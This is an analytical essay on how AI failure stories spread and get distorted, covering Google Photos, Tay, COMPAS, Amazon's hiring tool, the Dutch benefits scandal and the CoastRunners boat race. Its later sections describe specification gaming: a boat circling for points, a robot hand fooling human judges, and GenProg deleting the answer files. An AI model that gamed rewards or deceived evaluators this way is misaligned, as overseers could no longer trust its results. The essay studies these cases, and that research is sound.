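Suppose that companies run 5,000 AI systems, and that each has a 0.1% chance of failing this year in a way striking enough to become a famous story. Each system then has a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 5,000 systems avoid one is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one such failure is about 99.3%.

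Suppose instead that each system is ten times as likely to fail, with a 1% chance. At least one failure is then practically certain. Someone who hears about a failure would almost surely have heard about one at either rate, so the story hardly helps them tell which rate is true. If they started out thinking the two rates were equally likely, they should now give the higher one a 50.2% chance of being correct.

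With fewer systems, the same story would be much better evidence:

| Number of systems | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 1% | Probability that the rate is 1% after hearing of a failure (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 61% |
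| 5,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The top row applies when someone chooses one system in advance, tests it and sees it fail, and the bottom row applies when thousands of systems are running and journalists report whichever one fails. The two failures could be identical, so a reader who learns only the details of the failure cannot tell which row applies.

The calculation leaves the 1% rate as plausible as it was before, so it doesn't support dismissing a story as a freak event. A count of failures would easily distinguish the two rates, since we would expect about five failures at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher one.

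A single story is somewhat more informative in real cases. If only one failure in ten became public, the chance of hearing about any would be 39% at the lower rate and still 99% at the higher one, so a story should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 72%. Failures also may not be independent, because many products run on the same underlying model. 5,000 products might then amount to only a few dozen separate chances to fail, and a row higher up the table would apply.

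A single real case refutes a claim that something cannot happen, no matter how many systems are running, and is a good reason to doubt the reasoning behind the claim. An accident that engineers had ruled out can reasonably lower trust in their other calculations even if nobody is hurt, so treating an event as a signal is sometimes sound. The tank story can't refute anything if it never happened. The pneumonia detector that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from refutes the claim that a high score on held-back data proves a network has learned its task.

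### What remains after a correction

Information can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated this continued influence effect in 1994 with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that the closet where the fire started had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders. Some participants later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. When they answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, many of them still mentioned the paint or the gas, including people who could remember the correction.

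One explanation is that learning the closet was empty rules out the paint and gas as the cause of the explosions without supplying another. In a further experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some participants information pointing to arson instead, and these participants relied on the false information much less. Similarly, a correction that included Branwen's reconstruction of how a question at a talk turned into the tank story's finding might work better than one that said only that the story is probably untrue.

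Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in a 2020 meta-analysis and found that false information still influenced people after it was corrected, but the influence was small on average, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections were less effective when they came late or when people had heard the false information several times. Both conditions are common for anecdotes that circulate for years.

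Most of this research is about the facts of a particular event, such as what was in the closet, but a reader could fully accept that an AI incident never happened and still have a worse impression of AI than before. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, and they doubt that reassuring statements can cancel out frightening ones. That was a judgement, not an experimental result, but the carjacking study is consistent with it. Accurate figures in the same article did not undo the effect of the extreme cases.

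### Four predictions for stories about AI

None of these studies was about AI. People may react differently to a technology that they use every day and that changes from one year to the next, and it is also unusual in having no settled base rates. If AI stories do work like stories about carjackings and vaccines, experiments should find the following:

1. **Likelihood.** A story about an AI failure will raise how risky AI feels by more than it raises the percentage chance that people give for a harm, provided they have also seen a clear base rate. Without a base rate, which is how people usually meet these stories, the percentage will rise as well. The prediction is wrong if people who have seen a clear rate change their percentages as much as their feelings.

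2. **Type of risk.** A story will mainly increase concern about harms that resemble it, so the hiring tool and the blackmail story should raise different fears. Harms that no familiar story depicts should gain little, even if they are more probable. This is less certain than the first prediction, because it rests partly on Tversky and Kahneman's untested ideas about scenarios. An equal rise in concern about every kind of AI harm would count against it and would suggest that people read the story as a signal about AI in general.

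3. **Threat level.** Stories will persuade better than statistics when the threat is severe or personal, as with the drone and the blackmail, and less well when it is mild and remote, as with the boat race. A mild story could still cause alarm if people take it to mean that developers do not understand their own systems.

4. **Correction.** Telling people that a story is false or misleading will reduce its effect without removing all of it. A correction that explains what really happened will do better than a bare denial, and a general warning about vivid examples will do little. Felt risk should recover less than belief in the event itself, so a survey that asks only whether people still believe the story would make the correction look more successful than it was.

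## Biased algorithms that became standard examples, 2015 to 2021

Five stories about biased algorithms that spread between 2015 and 2021 are better documented than the tank story, which people told for decades although nobody could find the network in it. All five concern real systems, and the evidence includes screenshots, arrest data and a parliamentary inquiry. Retellings tend to misstate how much of the harm came from the algorithm and how much came from users, managers, officials or the law.

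### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

On 29 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, tweeted a screenshot showing that Google's new Photos app had filed pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under "gorillas". His tweets are still the best record of the error. HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As 'Gorillas'* (2015) includes one in which he said the app did this only with photos that included this friend.

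Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied on Twitter the same day. In the exchange shown in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, he asked to examine Alciné's account and soon reported that the app should no longer create groups with that label. Google told the BBC that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) also reports that Zunger promised longer-term work on choosing labels and recognising darker-skinned faces.

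ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) includes another of Zunger's remarks that most retellings leave out, that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. The "gorillas" label alone does not establish algorithmic bias, because neither the screenshots nor Google's replies included error rates by skin colour. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, later pointed out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

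*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (The New York Times, 2023) provided better evidence of bias. Two former Google employees said the company had trained the app on too few photos of Black people and had too few staff test the feature before release. Another source said Google's Nest home camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing. These recollections include no figures, but they make a systematic fault much more likely than a one-off mistake.

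Later reporting examined Google's fix. For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded 40,000 images into the app. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked, but "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those three terms. When The New York Times repeated the test with 44 images in 2023, searches for baboons and orangutans also returned nothing. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

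The software could probably still recognise a gorilla, and Google had only switched off the label. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, it returned photos of other gorillas without naming the animal. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an online exhibit, says that Apple "simply copied their fix", but the reporters had found only that Apple's app also missed most primates, and Apple declined to comment.

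### How far users steered Tay

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated how young Americans talk, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline in less than 16 hours. Some of its tweets were viciously racist. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter from a developers' handbook, lists the headlines that followed, which differ on who was to blame. CBS News wrote that the bot "Turned into a Nazi", while the *Washington Post* wrote that trolls turned Tay into a "Genocidal Maniac".

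The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports, from a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, that many of the nastiest were copied from users. Anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever came next. Tweets produced this way don't show what Tay had learned.

Tay also produced offensive tweets that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, though nobody had asked it to repeat either phrase. Users dictated much of the worst material, but The Verge did not count how many tweets were dictated, so any claim that users were responsible for "most" of them is a guess. Tay's contradictory tweets suggest that it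 had not adopted any set of views, despite the article's headline about Twitter teaching it.

Microsoft blamed Tay's behaviour on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Its apology, which the University of Texas teaching collection Ethics Unwrapped quotes at length, also said that the company had filtered Tay's material and stress-tested the bot. BBC's *Tay* described the problem as "nurture, not nature", which suggests that Tay was badly brought up but leaves out the repeat command. The explanation also suited Microsoft. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites a *Telegraph* journalist, Madhumita Murgia, who expected the company to steer the debate towards the hatefulness of Twitter users. Hostile users did exploit Tay, but Microsoft had chosen to let strangers use a bot that would publish their words as its own.

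### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, calculated them from 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which argued that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The story begins with two people arrested for petty theft, but unlike most anecdotes it came with data and a full account of the method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

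The reporters obtained scores for everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the defendants scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything from 5 up as "higher risk". Their tables give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
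|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The story became famous for the figures in the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a lower-risk score. After the reporters adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

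Northpointe first told ProPublica that it did not agree that the findings "accurately reflect the outcomes from the application of the model". In a fuller reply that July, its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that a judge could read a higher-risk score in about the same way for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of both groups with such scores were later arrested again.

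Both sides described the same data correctly. A formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows why their two standards of fairness conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. This was Northpointe's measure.
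- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless labels high-risk. This was ProPublica's main measure.

The formula follows from counting people. A share p of the group reoffends, and the tool flags 1 − FNR of them, so correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each one it flags correctly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

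Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people, but 50% of group A reoffend and only 40% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 975 | 780 |
| Others flagged | 650 | 520 |
| PPV | 975 of 1,625 (60%) | 780 of 1,300 (60%) |
| FPR | 650 of 1,500 (43%) | 520 of 1,800 (29%) |

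The tool flags more people in group A because more of them reoffend. With the share of correct flags (the PPV) held at 60%, more correct flags mean more wrong ones. Group A also has fewer people who would not have reoffended, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged, even without ill will or faulty code.

A designer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 29%, but only by changing the PPV or the share of reoffenders missed. Keeping the PPV at 60% would mean missing 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. Keeping the miss rate at 35% would raise group A's PPV to 69%, so the same label would mean a higher risk for people in that group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in general in 2016. The conflict disappears only in special cases, mainly when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

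In ProPublica's data, the false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In the formula, the gap in rearrest rates contributes a factor of 1.63 and the lower false-negative rate for Black defendants a factor of 1.38, while their slightly higher positive predictive value reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. The difference in rearrest rates therefore explains a large part of the gap in false positives, but that does not make the gap acceptable, because someone jailed over a wrong score is harmed just as much even if the score is equally reliable for everyone who received it.

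The formula's inputs can also be wrong. "Reoffending" in this dispute means being arrested again, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. ProPublica cites a Canadian research team that raised this possibility about another risk score. If it applies in Broward County, the PPVs could be equal for arrests but unequal for crimes.

Few accounts mention that, by Northpointe's standard, COMPAS was also flawed in how it rated women. Of the women it rated high-risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the same rating meant a lower risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

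ProPublica also made a mistake in selecting its data. It dropped people it could not follow for two years, but kept some who had been arrested again. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error barely affects the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it inflates the PPVs, so a smaller share of the people rated higher-risk were arrested again than the table suggests.

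The short version, that an algorithm was biased against Black defendants, leaves out Northpointe's side of the dispute. It can also give the impression that the scores determined whom judges jailed. ProPublica's analysis compared scores with later arrests and did not measure how much the scores changed judges' decisions.

### Amazon's experimental hiring tool

The Amazon story rests almost entirely on one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten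 years, mostly from men.

By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models for rating résumés favoured men for technical jobs. They gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that were more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

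Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true if Amazon meant that no recruiter treated the ratings as an assessment. It is unknown how much a low rating counted against a candidate, and the article identifies no woman who missed out on a job because of one.

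Retellings are more definite. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* says that the tool "was rejecting women candidates from the job". The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies that Amazon used the tool for three years, when it had spent those years developing it. Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, gives women's rugby as the example instead of the chess club.

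Privacy International also says that Amazon abandoned the tool because the company could not rule out further discrimination. Dastin's sources gave another reason, which most versions of the story omit. The tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. A company that hears only the popular version might conclude that removing the bias would leave a good recruiting tool, but the original account suggests that Amazon's tool would have needed replacing even without the bias.

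### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. For years the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, and people now often cite it as a case of an algorithm ruining lives.

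*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traces much of the trouble to a law that took effect in 2005. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the tax office had to work mechanically and exceptions would disrupt it.

Officials and judges then applied the law in an "all or nothing" way. A parent who had failed to pay part of their own contribution could lose the whole allowance and have to repay it. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a personal repayment plan, so the family had to pay everything in 24 monthly instalments or risk losing their car or home. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose two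 daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some of those removals may have had other causes.

According to Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), the tax office introduced a model in 2013 that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new application a risk score. Officials checked applications with high scores by hand, without being told why the scores were high. Amnesty's full report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), defines the score as the risk of inaccuracy. The model therefore flagged possible errors, not fraud, and it was people who treated incorrect forms as fraudulent.

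The model did discriminate, using Dutch citizenship as one of several dozen indicators. The data protection authority found this unnecessary and discriminatory, according to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament. In a later letter, the government acknowledged that nationality also entered the model through a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number.

Several facts suggest that most of the harm did not depend on the model. Parents at the childcare agency De Appelbloesem were already facing large repayments by early 2013, and parliament had debated their case in 2010 and 2011. An anti-fraud team set up in 2013 stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency, before anyone had investigated the parents individually. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recover that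 sum every year by reducing incorrect payments, which gave managers a reason to keep finding errors.

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal blamed legislators, ministries and administrative courts. Its findings don't show that the algorithm was harmless, because parliament had excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the committee's remit. Amnesty International examined the model and called it a small but important part of the scandal, adding that nobody knows how many people it harmed. From 2013, officials used the model to help select which applications to review. The law and the officials determined how much a parent owed for a mistake, so a parent selected at random would have owed the same amount.

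Retellings change how much blame the algorithm gets, sometimes within one organisation. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the press release for the same research, says that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused "as a result" of the algorithm's design. DutchNews.nl (2024) says the parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a "key part", which is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's remit. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) blames the algorithm and opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother whose repayment letter arrived in 2012. If Amnesty's date for the model is correct, the model cannot have selected her for that letter.

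The description in AI Incident Database's *Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm* is more careful and attributes the false accusations only "in part" to an algorithm. But it names a second nationality as the risk factor, whereas the indicator in the government's letter was whether a person had Dutch citizenship at all. The entry also lists the tax authority among the parties harmed.

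The government apologised and promised compensation, and in 2021 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, apologised for its rulings. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry still criticised the court in 2024 for approving the all-or-nothing approach after its disastrous effects were known, a failing that banning the algorithm would not have fixed.

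### Whether bias counts as misalignment

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a history of machine learning for general readers, helped recast these stories as cases of misalignment, though none had started out that way. Its introduction discusses COMPAS alongside OpenAI's boat race and a language program that had learned gender stereotypes, and treats all three as examples of how hard it is to get machines to do what people want. Later chapters cover the Google Photos labels and the mathematics of fairness.

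University courses do not always follow Christian's grouping. *COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a lecture in a course on fairness, begins as ProPublica did, with the lives of two defendants. Ethics Unwrapped presents Tay as an ethics case. A computer science course at the University of California, Davis, assigned Goodman's article on Amazon, and another course assigned ProPublica (2016) in spring 2025, but neither assignment shows that the teacher called the case an alignment failure. Christian's book is therefore much better evidence than syllabuses that such cases have become standard in alignment teaching.

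A good argument for the grouping is that in each case something easy to measure stood in for what people cared about, as points stood in for winning the boat race. Amazon wanted capable engineers, but its models selected résumés like those it had received before. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but COMPAS is judged against arrests. The Dutch tax office wanted to catch fraudsters, but its model was built to detect faulty applications. These cases should be more persuasive than the boat race to someone who doubts that a badly chosen target matters outside a laboratory.

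ProPublica and Northpointe had different standards for a fair COMPAS score, and no engineer could have satisfied both. The boat race doesn't raise this problem, because everyone can agree that a racing boat should finish the race. If alignment means following human values, someone has to choose between values that conflict. Leaving bias out of the subject of alignment would make that difficulty easier to overlook.

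The argument against grouping these cases as misalignment relies on the narrower sense of the term, in which a system pursues the wrong goal. Google wanted correct labels, but its app did the task badly because it had been trained on too few pictures of Black people. Northpointe's tool had the property the company was defending. When Tay repeated what users dictated, it did exactly what those users intended, so "misuse" describes much of the episode better. The broader definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes conflicts with human values and norms, would cover all of these cases, but it would also cover almost any harmful product that uses AI.

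Branwen's objection to the tank story applies here too. More varied photographs should help an app that confuses people with animals, but they would not fix a badly chosen objective. A student who learns about both problems under one name could reasonably expect the same remedy to work for both.

Amazon's tool fits the narrower definition best, since its makers wanted it to identify talent and it instead favored words that male engineers used. But its results were nearly random, so it wasn't effective at selecting for anything. The Dutch model fits the definition worst. Amnesty International argues that including nationality showed that the people who built or used the model assumed some nationalities were more prone to fraud. If so, the problem was their intention, because the model did what they meant it to do.

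## The boat race and the lists of specification gaming, 2016 to 2020

The boat race is simpler than any of the stories about biased algorithms, and the people who ran the experiment published their own account of it.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote that account for OpenAI in December 2016. They had been training programs to play games, including CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

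Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their program learned by trial and error, with the score as its reward. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

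That 20% is not quite a like-for-like comparison. The human players may have been trying to win the race, and OpenAI did not report how many there were or what instructions they had. The program circled because it was trained only on the score, and circling scored more than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

### Why circling was the best policy

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and the best policy earns the most reward in the long run. Programs of this kind usually give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten points one step from now count as 9.9, and ten points 20 steps from now count as about 8.2 (10 × 0.99^20).

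OpenAI did not publish the discount or the value of each target, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that one circle of the lagoon takes 20 steps and pays 10 points at the end. Each circle then counts for about 0.82 times as much as the one before, and circling forever is worth

10 × 0.99^20 / (1 − 0.99^20) ≈ 45 points.

Suppose also that the finish line is 200 steps away, that the boat earns nothing on the way, and that crossing the line ends the game. A bonus at the finish is then discounted to 0.99^200, or about 13.4%, of its face value, so it would have to be about 335 points to match the value of staying in the lagoon.

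| What the boat does | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Circles forever | 45 |
| Finishes for a bonus of 100, with no points on the way | 13 |
| Finishes for a bonus of 335, with no points on the way | 45 |
| Finishes for a bonus of 100, earning 10 points every 20 steps on the way | 52 |

The last row shows that the bonus needed depends heavily on where the targets are. If the boat can score as fast on the course as in the lagoon, any bonus above 45 makes finishing worthwhile, because it only has to replace the points from circling that the boat gives up when the game ends.

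In this example, a more far-sighted program would need a bigger bonus to finish the race, so short-sightedness is not to blame. With a discount factor of 0.999, the lagoon is worth about 495 points and the bonus has to reach about 604.

### Paying for progress without paying for circles

An obvious fix is to give the boat extra rewards for getting closer to the finish, a technique researchers call reward shaping. It helps a program that would otherwise have to reach the goal by luck before it learned anything, but it can also cause the fault it is meant to prevent.

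Victoria Krakovna, lead author of DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, keeps a public list of cases, and *Specification Gaming Examples* is a stored copy of it. One entry describes a simulated bicycle from 1998, which predates the boat by 18 years. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride around the goal in a stable loop. Another describes a soccer robot that earned rewards for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it.

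Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential, written Φ, gives every state of the game a number, such as how far along the course the boat is. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 0 far from the goal and 50 close to it, and γ is 0.99. Riding closer pays 0.99 × 50 − 0 = 49.5. Riding away again on the next step costs 50, which counts as 49.5 because it comes one step later. The bicycle gains nothing from the round trip.

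The same cancellation happens on any route. From a starting state s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left if the potential stays within fixed limits and is zero wherever the game ends. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the best policy doesn't change.

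*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea back to work by Porteus in 1975.

Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the boat from circling, however, because it preserves the best policy for the reward the program already has. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, the best policy is to circle. This kind of shaping could have helped only if OpenAI had first replaced the score with a reward for finishing the race.

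### The game, the designers or the boat

Retellings differ on where the faulty reward came from. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the agent received "a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track", which changed the best policy. This suggests that someone added a badly chosen reward to a sound objective, finishing the race. In OpenAI's account, the researchers added nothing and used the game's own score. An engineer who believed the DeepMind version could reasonably expect that replacing the shaping reward with a potential-based one would fix the problem.

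Dharna and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the game gives "additional points" for hitting pylons, which also suggests that it gives points for something else. The textbook case study from Broadview Press still blames the score but calls CoastRunners an Atari game, a mistake that doesn't affect the lesson. OpenAI's post shows a web game. The mistake may have arisen because Atari games are a standard test for this kind of program.

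If the fault lies in the game, the story is mostly about a poor choice of benchmark. Dharna and colleagues ask whether the boat would have learned to circle if the pylons had been placed slightly differently or the track had lacked a lagoon. OpenAI published no such test. Judging by the invented numbers, moving the targets could have been enough to prevent the circling, in which case the behaviour depended on how the level happened to be laid out.

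If the fault lies with the designers, the story applies more widely, because people use convenient measures everywhere. Krakovna and colleagues take this view, and their main example fits it better than the boat does, because the researchers in it wrote the faulty reward themselves, whereas OpenAI borrowed a game score designed to entertain players. The researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block over.

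Blaming the boat makes the least sense, because nobody had told it to win a race and so it had no instruction to misinterpret. Clark and Amodei come close to blaming it when they write that such algorithms "can break" and that designers should specify goals so that agents can't misinterpret them. Saying "the AI cheated" implies that it knew the rules. That is sometimes true of a language model that has read its instructions, which is one reason to be careful about using the boat as evidence about such models.

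OpenAI's proposed remedies also require the designers to do better. A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. It could learn from people's judgements of its play, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or it could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the goal, though they warned that it might infer the wrong one.

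Systems trained on human feedback could also game it. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The score was now the evaluators' judgement, which was again only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted.

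### From experiment to teaching aid

By 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues had included a simplified version of the boat race in a set of small test environments, and researchers still use it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which studies how a network's behaviour can change, describes a five-by-five grid with a square track and four arrows pointing clockwise. Each step loses 1 point, and entering an arrow square in the right direction earns 3. A program can therefore gain 1 point every two moves by stepping on and off the same arrow, without going around the track.

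The environment also has a second score, hidden from the program, that measures what the designers want. The 2026 experimenters trained their starting networks on that hidden score because a network trained only on the visible one "discovers the exploit by itself". The loophole surprised OpenAI in 2016, but anyone who uses the grid version already knows about it. Results from the grid version are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how often designers leave such loopholes by accident.

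Explainers for general readers have made the story slightly stronger. *Specification Gaming*, an online explainer with the same title as the DeepMind post, reports the 20% figure and adds that the boat "never finished a single race". That may be true of the trained boat, but OpenAI did not report whether it ever finished a race during training, when such programs try many different actions.

Courses now teach specification gaming. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of a student group at MIT, has a unit on badly specified rewards and specification gaming. BlueDot Impact's *Resources*, a reading list for an alignment course, pairs the topic with research on language models trained on human feedback. These outlines show that specification gaming is now a standard topic, but not how many teachers introduce it with the boat. The textbook case study is better evidence of the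 boat's use in teaching.

### How the lists came together

The best reason to compile a list of several dozen different loopholes is that someone who hears only about the boat may think OpenAI should have moved the targets, and that answer is less satisfying after seeing the other examples.

Krakovna's list began in 2018. *Specification gaming examples in AI* announced it as a master list merging several existing collections, and invited readers to submit more examples through a form. The list was limited to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". DeepMind's post two years later put the total at around 60, and the copy stored in 2024 has just over 60. Nine entries in that copy link to Branwen's essay on the tank legend, which also gathered documented alternatives to the legend.

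Many entries cite a research paper, but some rely on informal sources. One relies on a tweet by someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. Another relies on a Hacker News comment under an article about Microsoft's system for ranking employees.

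The entries also differ in the kind of fault they describe. In one, networks meant to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones relied on a spurious cue, the fact that the two kinds always came in alternating order. Another, about the game Montezuma's Revenge, carries a note that the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that clever solutions and loopholes lie on a spectrum, with no objective way of dividing them, so each entry depends on someone's judgement of what the designer wanted.

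Fourteen entries credit an earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Digital evolution means breeding programs or simulated creatures by copying the ones that score best, with small random changes. Researchers in the field seldom published their anecdotes, because when a program or creature exploits a bug, the experiment usually fails to answer its original question. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand anecdotes. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author.

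That makes the Lehman collection much more reliable than the tank story, and some of its cases show better than the boat why loopholes are hard to close. In one project, Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity got, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. The next creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head, toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

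William Punch had a similar experience while helping physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, got a different impossible answer and ended the collaboration.

Closing loopholes sometimes works. GenProg, a program that fixes bugs in other software, once got perfect scores by deleting the files that contained the correct answers. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually repaired programs properly after the researchers tightened the tests or banned certain tricks.

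### What a list can show about frequency

A list like Krakovna's can show that a kind of failure exists and takes many forms. It is good evidence that the boat race was not an isolated case, since the examples involve different programs, tasks and research teams over several decades.

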